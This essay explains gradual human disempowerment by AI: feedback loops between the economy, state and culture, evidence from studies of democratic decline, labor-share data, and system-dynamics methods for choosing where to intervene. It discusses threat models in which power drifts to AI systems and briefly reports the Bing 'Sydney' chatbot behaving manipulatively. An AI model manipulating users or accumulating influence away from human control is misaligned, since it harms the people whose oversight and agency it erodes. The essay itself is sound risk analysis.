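# Choosing where to intervene against gradual human disempowerment by AI

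## What is being lost, and what an intervention can change

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in all three. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term for a danger that had received less attention than people misusing AI, for instance to build new bioweapons, or AI systems abruptly seizing power. It can happen without anyone planning it. Firms, governments and individuals hand tasks to AI because it does them better or more cheaply, and each handover slightly weakens the reason powerful institutions have had to take ordinary people into account.

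Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities even though output keeps growing. They think absolute disempowerment could end in extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or cripple civilization, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. This implies that interventions need to protect people's means of regaining influence as well as the influence they have now. For example, people can still reverse some losses if parliaments can repeal laws and voters can remove officials.

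### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues claim that today's economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, with terrible exceptions, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, buying, striking and boycotting. Institutions also need human labor and thought to run, so those in charge have to keep people fed, trained and more or less willing. Kulveit and colleagues believe that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

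The economy is the clearest example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labor for more than a century. Someone who buys a cup of coffee relies on farmers, shippers and baristas who mostly work for their own reasons. They supply the coffee because buyers have money, and most buyers have money because somebody needs their work.

States depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers, and work as officials who apply the law and can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their people, to show what happens when that dependence is weak. Kulveit told CBS News in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that such states tend to be authoritarian. The comparison only partly applies to AI. An oil state still needs human police and clerks, which a heavily automated state might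 not, but a rich democracy would enter the transition with working courts and elections that many oil states never had.

Culture has depended on people in a different way, because ideas and customs need people to carry them. A custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. This limited the harm that culture could do, though it could still do a lot.

### How AI weakens both supports

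Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to decide which sum is worth doing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people for that work too, and eventually for nearly all cognitive work. Wages would then stop being people's main source of income, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want. CBS News illustrates why goodwill does not prevent this with a hypothetical hammer factory whose owner would like to keep every worker. A rival installs robots that work all night, customers buy the cheapest hammer, and the owner has to automate too or close.

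In an interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes the loss as one of bargaining power. Everybody has labor, which is valuable and which nobody can confiscate. Anyone who wants to stage a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs many other people to go along, and their reluctance limits what the organizer can do. If money could buy as much AI labor as the computers would support, that limit would disappear. Hadshar worries most about a small group of humans gathering power in this way. Kulveit and colleagues add the possibility that much of the power passes to AI systems with no human group in command, in which case ordinary citizens would lose the same bargaining power.

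Deliberate control weakens as well. Threatening to strike gives workers little leverage over an employer who has an AI substitute ready, and a boycott by people with shrinking incomes costs a company less. People can keep voting while their votes decide less. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, worked with the mathematician Alvin Moon to model how AI could erode human agency. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he describes three mechanisms: automation can remove people from a decision, AI systems can in effect join the group that decides, or AI can select the options that human decision-makers see. He calls the last mechanism agenda control and thinks it is the subtlest, since people do not know about options they were never shown.

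In culture, AI systems can now write, recommend and converse, so ideas may spread with less and less help from people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the posts and articles entered the training data of later models, some of which take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues grant that the harm was small, but the case matters to them because the personality survived partly by being easy for machines to reproduce.

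### How a loss in one system reaches the others

These systems can correct one another, as when states regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same channels carry harmful influence just as well. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape legislation and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers can do the same, with more money after each replacement. Relying on one system to make up for another's failure can also backfire, as when people who have lost their wages come to depend on the state for their income.

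In system dynamics, the study of systems whose parts affect one another, a link is one causal connection, such as the effect of lost income on political influence. John Sterman of MIT, in The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, insists that links be causal. Ice-cream sales and murders rise together in hot weather, but cutting ice-cream consumption would not prevent any murders.

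Links can form a reinforcing loop, in which a change leads to more of the same change. Suppose a wave of automation cuts wages. Workers then have less to give to unions and campaigns and pay less tax, so their political influence falls, while the firms that automated grow richer. The legislature passes laws that favor replacing workers, for example by taxing wages more heavily than AI systems. Employers replace more workers, and wages fall again.

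Sterman recommends testing a loop this way, by changing one quantity slightly and following the effect until it returns to that quantity. A shortcut is to count the links whose two ends move in opposite directions, since an even count means the loop is reinforcing. Here the count is two, because less worker influence brings more laws that favor replacement, and more of those laws bring lower wages. Sterman warns that the shortcut fails whenever someone mislabels a link, which is easy to do.

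In a balancing loop, a change sets off a response that reduces it. The same fall in wages could lead angry voters to elect a government that protects jobs, and wages would recover. In her essay on leverage points, the systems analyst Donella Meadows gives the thermostat as the standard example and democracy as another, in which voters learn what their representatives do and keep them or vote them out. She adds that the strength of such a loop has to be judged against the pressure on it. For example, a thermostat can keep a house warm on a cold day, but not if someone opens all the windows.

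In the wage example both loops run through political influence. While workers have enough of it, lost wages provoke a correction. When they have too little, lost wages feed the next round of losses. So the same shock can fade away in one country and compound in another, and an observer who looks only at wages may not be able to tell which is happening. (Whether each of these links exists in reality, and how strong it is, takes evidence that a diagram cannot supply.)

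A leverage point is a place in a system where a small change produces a large and lasting effect. A single payment to displaced workers raises their incomes once but doesn't change any of the system's links. A rule that weakened the link between a company's wealth and its influence over legislators would alter every later round if it worked, but it may well not work. Meadows, who ranks kinds of intervention by their power, remarks that no cap on campaign contributions has cleaned up politics.

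### Four kinds of response

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible responses into four kinds:

- Measuring the loss. Governments and researchers could track AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it.
- Limiting AI influence. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue progressively to pay for human participation. Social norms against overly autonomous AI belong here too.
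- Strengthening human influence. The proposals include faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests, and a requirement that AI output in law or science stay understandable to humans.
- Aligning the whole system. This means working out how a civilization of interacting people, institutions and AI systems could keep serving human interests. The authors call the research field "ecosystem alignment" and say that it still lacks a convincing picture of the goal.

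"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that limits on AI influence will probably serve mostly as stopgaps. Limiting AI's influence means giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more a company gains by evading the limit. Countries face the same problem. If some of them forgo the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least influence. International coordination could ease this, but the pressure against coordinating would grow as AI improves.

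The other three kinds of intervention also have gaps. Measurement changes nothing until someone acts on it. More direct democracy could leave the state exposed to AI's effects on culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, since a perfectly obedient system can still take over a job that gave someone leverage. The paper does maintain that intervention is possible now.

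### Who has to choose, and how soon

Without a complete plan, people have to choose among partial measures. A legislature can pass only so many difficult laws in a session, and a foundation has a fixed budget. Because the loops are connected, pressure from one may undo a success in another. A measure can also do damage. Meadows's teacher Jay Forrester liked to describe companies where everyone had found the leverage point but was pushing it hard in the wrong direction. Meadows also reports that systems analysts have no quick formula for finding leverage points in an unfamiliar system.

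Writers on disempowerment disagree about where to begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point, arguing that distorted values produce distorted politics, which produces bad economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption and distorts values further. *Position* (2026) starts with public revenue. It proposes a tax on tokens, the units AI companies use to measure model usage, and urges legislators to pass it before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. It supports this partly by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich countries. Their wealth makes them better illustrations of relative disempowerment, since their citizens can be comfortable and still be unable to vote out their rulers.

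The people choosing where to intervene can affect different parts of the problem. Legislators control taxes, oversight rules and how elections are run. Funders decide which research and organizations survive. Unions can bargain over how an employer introduces AI as long as the employer still needs their members. AI companies design the products, and Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that they and their business customers should build in "strategic friction", meaning fixed steps at which a person has to stay involved. Researchers can find out which links are real, but if they are wrong, they mislead everyone else.

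None of these groups can treat the choice as distant. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). What the systems can do is better evidence about the displacement of people than when they were released. In *Humanity may be experiencing the five stages of AI grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik describes asking a chatbot for the options that a White House adviser might present in a home care crisis. It returned a memo with proposals on federal grants, Medicaid pay and caregiver visas, a fiscal accounting, and a political strategy that he had not requested. Fakti's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer*, a summary of an analysis by the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, reports that the best AI system in one study solved 98% of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics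 for less than $3 each, and that Meta's assistant Muse can work inside a user's email and bank accounts. These examples show ability, but they don't show that governments or firms have handed over their decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress, and a stall would make some precautions look premature. But a tax or an oversight rule can take years to draft, pass and enforce, while four companies released 44 major models in 2026 by the middle of November, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report.

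## Check which links exist and which are giving way

A legislator who taxes AI companies to protect workers' political influence is assuming that income affects influence. If it doesn't, or if the effect is small, the tax may still raise money but it won't interrupt any loop. So the first step is to list every link a plan relies on and check what evidence supports each one.

### Drawing the map

Kulveit and colleagues provide a starting point. They diagram how the economy, culture and the state influence one another, and their appendix describes the influence in each of the six directions. Companies shape culture by advertising and buying media outlets, and they shape politics through lobbying, donations and sometimes bribes. Governments decide which contracts courts will enforce, what schools teach and which forms of expression are legal. Culture affects politics through public opinion.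 It also affects the economy; for instance, a stigma against an industry can leave it short of recruits. Kulveit and colleagues say their list is incomplete.

To test a map like this, a planner has to define its parts as variables that can rise or fall. Nobody can check whether "culture" affects "the economy", but a planner can track the share of voters who approve of replacing welfare caseworkers with AI. It also helps to separate what people have already seen from what AI might add. Companies already lobby, but the history of tobacco lobbying is only partial evidence about whether profits from AI will buy enough influence to change tax law.

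Each link then needs a label. A link is observed if someone has documented the cause producing the effect. It is inferred if a similar link is well documented and there is a good reason to expect an AI version. It is speculative if it depends on abilities or institutions that don't exist yet, or on behavior that nobody has studied. A first attempt might look like this:

| Link | Documented without AI | Version with AI | Label for the AI version |
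|---|---|---|---|
| Economy to state | Tobacco companies influenced legislation for decades | AI profits pay for laws that favor replacing workers | Inferred |
| Economy to culture | Companies buy advertising and media outlets | Social media owners who invest in AI make people more accepting of it | Ownership observed, effect inferred |
| State to economy | Tax and contract law affect who profits | Payroll taxes and labor rules push firms toward AI, which carries few such costs | Cost gap observed, effect inferred |
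| State to culture | Governments censor media and set curricula | A government uses AI to control what citizens read and hear | Inferred |
| Culture to state | Public opinion affects elections | Ideas that spread without human help change how people vote | Speculative |
| Culture to economy | Stigma leaves an industry short of recruits | People attached to AI companions hand more of their spending decisions to AI | Speculative |

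The planner should note next to each label what would change it. The first row would become "observed" if, for example, AI companies paid to promote a bill and a legislature passed it against the wishes of most voters.

The table leaves out a link that matters more to the argument than any of the six it lists, the link from a state's need for its citizens to how well it treats them. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work arguing that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers, so the link is reasonably well supported for the past. But no state has ever run without its citizens' work, and even oil states still need human police. The claim that states would treat citizens worse if AI replaced their work is therefore "inferred" at best, even though much of the case for worrying about disempowerment rests on it.

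### Current figures and their limits

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each system but give no current values. They also admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against. Several of the indicators could change for reasons that have little to do with human influence.

AI's share of output is hard to measure. If a lawyer uses an AI system to draft a contract in one hour instead of eight, a statistician could credit the seven saved hours to the lawyer, the AI company or the law firm that pays for the software. Even a good estimate would not show who controls the output. People might keep more influence in a country where AI produces half of all output and millions of people own the systems than in one where AI produces a fifth and one family owns them.

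The share of major corporate decisions that AI makes has a similar problem. A manager who approves every candidate the software recommends is recorded as the decision-maker, and so is a director who picks one of three options that an AI system shortlisted. An auditor could count how often people overrule the software, but a low count might only mean that the software is good.

The complexity of legislation can also be a misleading indicator. Legislators wrote tangled tax codes long before AI, and a one-page law that lets an AI system decide who gets disability benefits would count as simple. Kulveit and colleagues sensibly want to measure the AI-made share of widely consumed content, since unread articles have little influence. But someone would still have to decide how to classify an article that a journalist outlined, a model drafted and an editor rewrote, and this share would not measure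 whether anyone's views had changed.

The data on work are better. US businesses are producing more with about the same amount of labor. According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, output outside farming rose 1.7% in the second quarter of 2026, while hours worked rose only 0.3%. These estimates are preliminary, and Indeed Hiring Lab lists early effects of AI as only one possible cause, along with other efficiency gains and better allocation of existing workers.

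Workers are also receiving a smaller part of what businesses produce. The usual measure is the labor share, which the Federal Reserve's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (FRED, 2026) defines as labor compensation divided by output in current dollars. Indeed Hiring Lab puts it at 54.1% for US nonfarm businesses in the first quarter of 2026, down from 65% in the early 1950s, and calls this the lowest share on record. Fortune's *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947* gives a lower figure, 53.8%, for the third quarter of 2025. Government statisticians revise these estimates, which may explain the conflict, and a difference of a few tenths of a point is too small to rely on. These figures also aren't directly comparable with the stable 60% that Kulveit and colleagues report, which is a share of the whole country's GDP.

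The fall in the labor share is real, but AI can't account for most of it. Fortune gives an average of 55.6% for the 2020s so far, so most of the drop from 65% came before AI could do much office work. The labor share includes both chief executives' salaries and cleaners' wages, so it can hold steady while most workers' share falls. It also measures only income, and workers with 54% of output and strong unions may have more influence than workers with 60% and no unions.

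Employment of young people in jobs that AI can partly do should respond sooner, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Overall hiring has slowed. Fortune reports that US employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024. But higher interest rates or weak demand can slow hiring too. To isolate AI's effect, a researcher would have to compare beginners with experienced workers in the same occupations, and with beginners in occupations that AI barely affects. Even then, the cause might be what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop training people, and people stop acquiring skills, because they expect AI to take over the work later. Beginners' jobs could disappear this way before AI can do them well.

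Surveys of how many firms use AI are easy to misread. A company may answer "yes" whether one clerk uses a chatbot to tidy up emails or its purchasing runs without human buyers. Disempowerment depends on how much work a firm has delegated and whether it could take that work back.

### Which political protections fail first

Researchers have better evidence about the state, because they can study democracies that have declined at different times over more than a century. This evidence helps them identify the weakest link, the protection that now gives way most easily.

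Most of the evidence comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that asks experts to rate political institutions in nearly every country. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) uses V-Dem ratings to study all 69 completed episodes between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy declined substantially. Democracy broke down in 62 of them. The paper tracks 31 indicators: seven on legislatures, courts and other limits on the executive, 13 on media, civil society and public discussion, and 11 on elections and parties.

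A decline can take two years in one country and fifteen in another, so the researchers merged consecutive years in which no indicator changed into a single "state". They compared the indicators, all scored from 0 to 4, in pairs. If one indicator was higher than another in more than half of the states, they inferred that the higher one declined later. For example, a hypothetical country passes through four states in which its courts score 3, 2, 1 and 1 while its elections score 3, 3, 3 and 2. Elections score higher in three of the four states, so courts count as having declined earlier. The researchers repeated this for every pair to rank all 31 indicators.

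On average, legislatures and courts weakened first, then media and civil society, and finally elections. Sato and colleagues had expected media and civil society to weaken first, based on the political scientist Juan Linz's account of democratic breakdown. Their main conclusions held when they required one indicator to be higher in two-thirds of the states instead of half. The order was very similar whether or not democracy survived, but legislative oversight of the executive, legislative investigations and the independence of election authorities tended to fall earlier in countries where democracy broke down. Since only seven democracies survived, these earlier declines are a useful warning sign but not a strong basis for prediction.

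The method compares levels, not dates, which can mislead. If press freedom stayed at 2 throughout an episode while elections fell from 4 to 3, the method would rank the press as the earlier decliner even though it never changed. Sato and colleagues therefore have to assume that a 2 for the press means the same as a 2 for elections. They also acknowledge that unobserved causes may partly explain their results. *Chains in Episodes of Democratization* (Morrison, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2026), written by several of the same researchers, says existing quantitative methods can't analyze long, many-stage patterns across many variables, and proposes a new method for countries that are becoming more democratic.

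*How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), an updated version of the study, covers 63 episodes from 1900 to 2022 and finds the same order. It also finds that in the current wave of democratic decline, which the 2022 version dates from 1994, media and civil society tend to weaken later than in earlier periods.

V-Dem's own public statements suggest the opposite. When the institute released its 2025 report, the University of Gothenburg's *Restrictions to freedom of expression as democracy loses ground* quoted its research leader, Staffan Lindberg, one of Sato's co-authors, as saying that freedom of expression "is often first to be attacked". The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) says freedom of expression is often the first "domino" to fall, and reports that it got substantially worse in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025. Clean elections got worse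 in 22 and legislative constraints in 21.

These counts measure how widespread each kind of decline is, not the order in which declines happen, and they include countries such as Myanmar and Belarus that were not liberal democracies to begin with. Sato and colleagues look only at declines that began in democracies and had ended by 2021, which leaves out 12 ongoing declines. The two claims could also both be true. If a government attacked newspapers first but weakened them slowly, then took over the courts in a single year, the courts would have the lower score for most of the episode.

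A third study, Wunsch and Blanchard's *Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies* (2022), groups countries by their histories instead of averaging them. It followed 79 countries that moved toward democracy from 1974 onward, up to 2020. For every year, it classified elections, media and civil society, and limits on the executive into categories such as "weak" or "dismantled". An algorithm then grouped countries with similar histories, based on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it would take to turn one history into another. Thirty-five countries were broadly stable, though many of those were stable at a low level of democracy. Among the rest, the study found "no universal template". Media and civil society were the most vulnerable. Courts and parliaments held up better, but a full reversal of democracy was more likely where governments dismantled them. In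 Serbia, all three kinds of protection declined at almost the same time from 2012.

Taken together, these studies make it seem likely that restrictions on media and civil society are the most common form of decline, and that the loss of legislatures and courts is more dangerous. This reading is tentative, partly because all of the studies use V-Dem ratings and would share any errors in them. The general order is also a poor guide to any particular country. Sato and colleagues found that media and civil society tend to give way earlier in countries with longer democratic experience, presumably because the courts are harder to attack. Yet in the United States, according to a summary by Democracy Without Borders, V-Dem's 2026 report names legislative constraints as the "worst affected" part of democracy, at their lowest point in over 100 years. The worst affected institution need not be the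 first one affected, but someone who protected only newspapers because old democracies usually lose those first would have missed the larger loss.

The evidence only partly applies to AI. In the recent cases, the cause is typically an elected leader who wants fewer limits on his power, but gradual disempowerment may involve no such leader. Politicians could ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, while courts stay independent and elections stay clean. None of Sato's 31 indicators covers who drafted a law. The order could also change. A leader who needs human judges, officials and police to cooperate has to move step by step, but one with automated police might start anywhere.

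### Doubts that the loops exist

Evidence for individual links doesn't show that they form a loop, or that the loop is strong enough to grow. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain only feedback that makes the risks worse and leave out people who notice what is happening and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in creative industries have recently gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the people AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than earlier workers did.

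He also points out that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. If the public blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, the political reaction can be just as strong as if AI had caused them. So a balancing loop on the map could start before AI has displaced many workers, or fail to start after it has displaced millions.

Jedlička also doubts that events would follow the same course everywhere. The European Union has stronger labor protections and stricter AI laws than the United States, and may absorb job losses with less conflict. If he is right, a single map for the whole world is a mistake, because the same link may need a different label in the European Union than in the United States.

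Jedlička overstates his case when he writes that Kulveit and colleagues ignore corrective feedback. They consider it and conclude that it will fail, because the same incentives to use AI act on the economy, culture and the state at once, which makes them doubt that the three will keep correcting one another. They also expect competition to push out decision-makers who resist, and AI to help governments predict and prevent unrest. Neither they nor Jedlička estimate how strong the feedback is, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also imagines that people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies might organize to defend them, in which case political mobilization would strengthen the reinforcing loop too.

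Another doubt comes from people who regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity, which spreads only as fast as firms and agencies can reorganize their work around it. If they're right, the loops may exist but take decades to run, and legislatures will have time to respond. The modest US productivity figures fit this view, though they would also fit a fast change that has only just begun. Even a slow change can be hard to reverse. Jedlička gives the example of railways, where early choices of track width shaped whole networks because changing them later was so costly. A welfare agency that dismisses its caseworkers over ten years may find it as hard to get them back as one that dismisses them in a single year.

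Some people also argue that voters rarely surrender rights they have already won, and some evidence supports them. In Sato and colleagues' ranking, the right to vote comes at the very end of the decline, whether or not democracy survives. The University of Gothenburg also counts ten countries, including Brazil and Poland, that have halted and begun to reverse a decline. But the right to vote can lose its effect even where people keep it. According to the V-Dem Institute, 46% of the world's population lives in electoral autocracies, where people vote but the elections or the freedoms around them fall well short of democratic standards. Many of the leaders who weakened democracy in recent decades first won an election, including Hugo Chávez, who promised Venezuelans a better form of democracy.

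The 62 breakdowns in 69 episodes are weaker evidence against relying on voters than they seem, because an episode enters the data only after a substantial decline. If voters removed a leader before he did much harm, the country would not be on the list. The figures are some evidence that correction often fails once a decline is well under way, but they don't show how often it succeeds before that.

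### Two common errors

People worried about disempowerment can easily draw only reinforcing loops, because those are what they are looking for. To correct for this, a planner can take each reinforcing loop and write down who would lose from it, what they could do, and how long that would take. For the loop in which automation lowers wages and political influence, the list might include unions that strike, voters who elect a government that taxes AI, and courts that block dismissals. Some of these responses will turn out to be weak, as strikes are once an employer can replace the strikers. But if a map leaves them out, every shock on it ends in disaster, and the planner cannot see that strengthening an existing response might work better than inventing a new one. The planner should label corrective responses too, since "voters will react" is often no better supported than the loop it is supposed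 to stop.

People also mistake a correlation for a link, for example when reading studies of democratic decline. Even if media restrictions usually come before unfair elections, protecting the media might not protect the elections. The same leader may have planned both and started with whichever was easier, and he might then rig the election even if the newspapers stayed free.

Wunsch and Blanchard found a group of eight countries where media and civil society weakened while courts, parliaments and elections stayed reasonably strong almost throughout. So losing one protection doesn't automatically bring down the others, at least not within the period they studied. A researcher could test the link from media to courts by comparing these eight with countries that had similar media restrictions and whose courts then weakened too. If the two groups differed mainly in how independent the judges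 were at the start, the link would look weaker, and an intervention that relied on it would need a different justification.

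## Find the link whose change matters most

A planner who has checked every link on the map may still have ten that look real and only enough money to work on one. People choosing among them tend to treat three separate questions as one: which link is weakest, which is decisive, and which they can influence at an acceptable cost.

The decisive link is the one where a given amount of effort most slows the combined losses, which may not be the weakest link. If the pattern in the studies of democratic decline is causal, the press was the weakest link in many of those countries, but the courts were closer to decisive because losing them was more dangerous. A foreign foundation might still choose to support the press, because it can pay reporters but has no say in who becomes a judge.

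### An example small enough to compute

The numbers in this example are invented only to show how the reasoning works. E is people's loss of economic influence and P is their loss of political influence, measured on the same scale. In the next period, the economic loss is aE + bP and the political loss is cE + dP.

Here a is the part of an economic loss that persists or renews itself after any recovery, and d is the same for a political loss. Each point of political loss causes b points of economic loss, for instance through laws that favor replacing workers. Each point of economic loss causes c points of political loss, for instance because poorer unions campaign less.

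Suppose a = 0.9, b = 0.4, c = 0.3 and d = 0.5, and a wave of layoffs causes an economic loss of 10 and no political loss. One period later the economic loss is 9 and the political loss is 3. The losses are then 9.3 and 4.2, 10.1 and 4.9, and 11.0 and 5.5 in the next three periods. Someone who checked after one period would have seen the economy recovering, but both losses soon grow by about 10% a period, with the economic loss about twice as large as the political one.

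The growth factor is the number that multiplies the combined losses each period once they have settled into this steady pattern. Above 1 the losses grow, and below 1 they die out. To find it, suppose both losses change by the same factor g each period, so that aE + bP = gE and cE + dP = gP. Eliminating E and P gives (g − a)(g − d) = bc, and the larger solution is:

g = (a + d)/2 + √(((a − d)/2)² + bc)

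With the numbers above, g is 0.7 + √(0.04 + 0.12) = 1.10, so losses grow. If the economy and politics didn't affect each other, an economic loss would shrink by a tenth each period and a political loss by half.

Now cut each number in turn, first by 0.2 and then by a third of its value:

| Number | What it measures | Value | Growth factor after a cut of 0.2 | Growth factor after a cut of a third |
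|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Economic loss that persists | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| b | Economic loss caused by political loss | 0.4 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| c | Political loss caused by economic loss | 0.3 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| d | Political loss that persists | 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Because b and c enter the formula only as a product, cutting either one by a third has the same effect, and a planner can pick whichever is easier to weaken by a given proportion. In the earlier loop between wages and politics, for example, public money for campaigns might weaken the effect of income on political influence, and a constitutional right to strike might weaken the effect of lost political influence on labor law. If both measures weakened their links by the same proportion, they would work equally well.

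The ranking depends on how the planner measures effort. A cut of 0.2 removes two-thirds of c but only half of b, which is why c does better in that column. Both columns are stand-ins for what a budget can buy. Suppose a year's money could lower c by 0.2 but a by only 0.05, since getting displaced people back into good jobs depends on the whole economy. The growth factor would be 0.98 after the cut to c and 1.06 after the cut to a, so c would be decisive even though a comes first in both columns.

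Swapping a and d reverses which persistent loss matters more. The growth factor is still 1.10, but cutting d by 0.2 now lowers it to 0.96, while cutting a by 0.2 lowers it only to 1.06. Two countries could therefore be losing influence at the same speed but need to intervene in different places.

The example also shows that the weakest link can be a misleading guide to where to intervene. Suppose d had risen from 0.3 to 0.5 in a few years because the legislature lost its expert staff, while the other three numbers stayed the same. Bringing d back to 0.3 would leave the growth factor at 1.06, and even reducing d to zero would leave it at 1.02. Restoring the legislature would still seem a natural priority because newspapers would be full of stories about it.

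The ranking also doesn't depend on where the losses start. A political loss of 10 with no economic loss would eventually grow by the same 10% a period. This weakens the case that *Memetic Capture* makes for starting with culture. The paper's evidence is that recommendation algorithms on social media have radicalized political discourse and shifted election results, though the work it cites dates from 2014. If the evidence is sound, it supports a link from culture to the state, but it doesn't show that weakening this link would slow the losses more than weakening another one.

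(The example leaves out rerouting, in which pressure moves into another channel after one closes, and it adds losses together, whereas people might keep their influence as long as any one protection holds.)

### Methods that need a full model

System dynamics has several methods for finding the links and loops that matter in models too large to work by hand. Eigenvalue elasticity analysis is the closest to the calculation above. It measures the percentage by which an eigenvalue, here the growth factor, changes when one link or loop changes by 1%. In the example, cutting a by 1% lowers the growth factor by 0.61%. The same cut in b or c lowers it by 0.14%, and in d by 0.11%.

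Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019) point out in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* that this method can find where a policy would have the most effect, but only if the model accurately represents the system. Current software also requires a model's variables to change smoothly. To analyze a model of service quality, the researcher Rogelio Oliva had to remove one variable and rewrite some equations, which altered the results. A model of disempowerment would have the same problem because laws take effect on a particular day and parties either win or lose elections.

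Schoenberg and colleagues propose a simpler method, Loops that Matter, which scores each link by the share of a variable's latest change that came from one cause. If wages fell by 10 points and automation alone would have lowered them by 6, the link from automation to wages would score 0.6, with a plus or minus sign for its direction. Multiplying the scores around a loop gives the loop's score. A loop or set of loops is dominant over a period if it accounts for at least half of the change across the whole model.

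The method was tested on a standard model of yeast that multiplies in a closed vessel and produces alcohol. For roughly the first half of the simulation, reproduction dominates. Then the dominant loop becomes the one in which alcohol slows reproduction, followed by deaths from alcohol and finally natural deaths. Someone who studied only the first half would have concluded that reproduction mattered most. In a model of disempowerment, the dominant loop could likewise shift from wages to politics while a funder was still working on wages.

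Loops that Matter gives every loop a score of zero when nothing is changing, so it can't find the important loops in a stable society before a shock. It also leaves out forces from outside the model, which for a single country may include the falling price of AI. Its most important weakness is that it measures how much a loop contributes to what is happening now, while a planner needs to know what weakening the loop would do.

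In an older test, which comes closer to the planner's question, the modeler deletes a loop and runs the model again. *A Comparison of Loop Dominance Methods* (Hayward and Roach) describes a model of a disease that people never recover from. Infected people infect others, which speeds up the spread, and the shrinking number of healthy people slows it down. Without the first loop, the spread slows from the start, and without the second, it accelerates until nobody is left to infect. In the two-variable example, the growth factor falls to 0.68 without the persistence of economic loss, to 0.90 without the loop between the two systems, and only to 1.02 without the persistence of political loss.

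Large models have too many loops to analyze every one. Jay Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* model of a city has 43,722,744, according to *Finding the Loops that Matter* (2020). Software can instead search for the strongest loops at each moment. It repeats the search because, as *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (2020) explains, a list made once can miss loops that become important later. A modeler's small choices can also affect the results. In *Improving Loops that Matter*, Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein found that the original scores changed when a modeler drew two flows as one, and they corrected the formula.

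Still, the methods often agree when applied to the same model. Hayward and Roach applied several of them to a model of a factory that hires and fires workers to keep its inventory steady. The methods all identified one loop as the cause of the swings in inventory and another as the reason the swings gradually faded. We lack a model of AI and society to apply them to.

### What a diagram alone can tell

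A system is controllable if someone can steer it from any state to any other in a limited time. Analyzing the controllability of a network requires only a diagram of which variables affect which. In *Structural controllability and management of cascading regime shifts*, Rocha and Crépin (2025) applied this approach to 30 abrupt ecological changes, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. For each, they looked for the variables whose removal would break every feedback loop, then added any others a manager would need to influence to steer the rest of the system.

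Preventing the ice sheet's collapse would require influencing at least 40% of the variables in its diagram. Joining that diagram to one for another ecological change raised the figure to 49% on average and 64% at most. But joining diagrams can also lower the figure, as with a shift in marine food webs, which takes about 66% of the variables to manage on its own and 53% when joined with a shift in kelp forests. Joint management is easier when two problems share outside causes, such as fertilizer use, and harder when joining them creates new loops.

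Both effects could apply to disempowerment. If competition to use cheaper AI were the only thing connecting the economy, the state and culture, reducing that pressure would help all three. But Kulveit and colleagues also describe each system influencing the other two, which creates new loops. Rocha and Crépin found that acting on outside causes alone was not enough to control any of the 30 changes.

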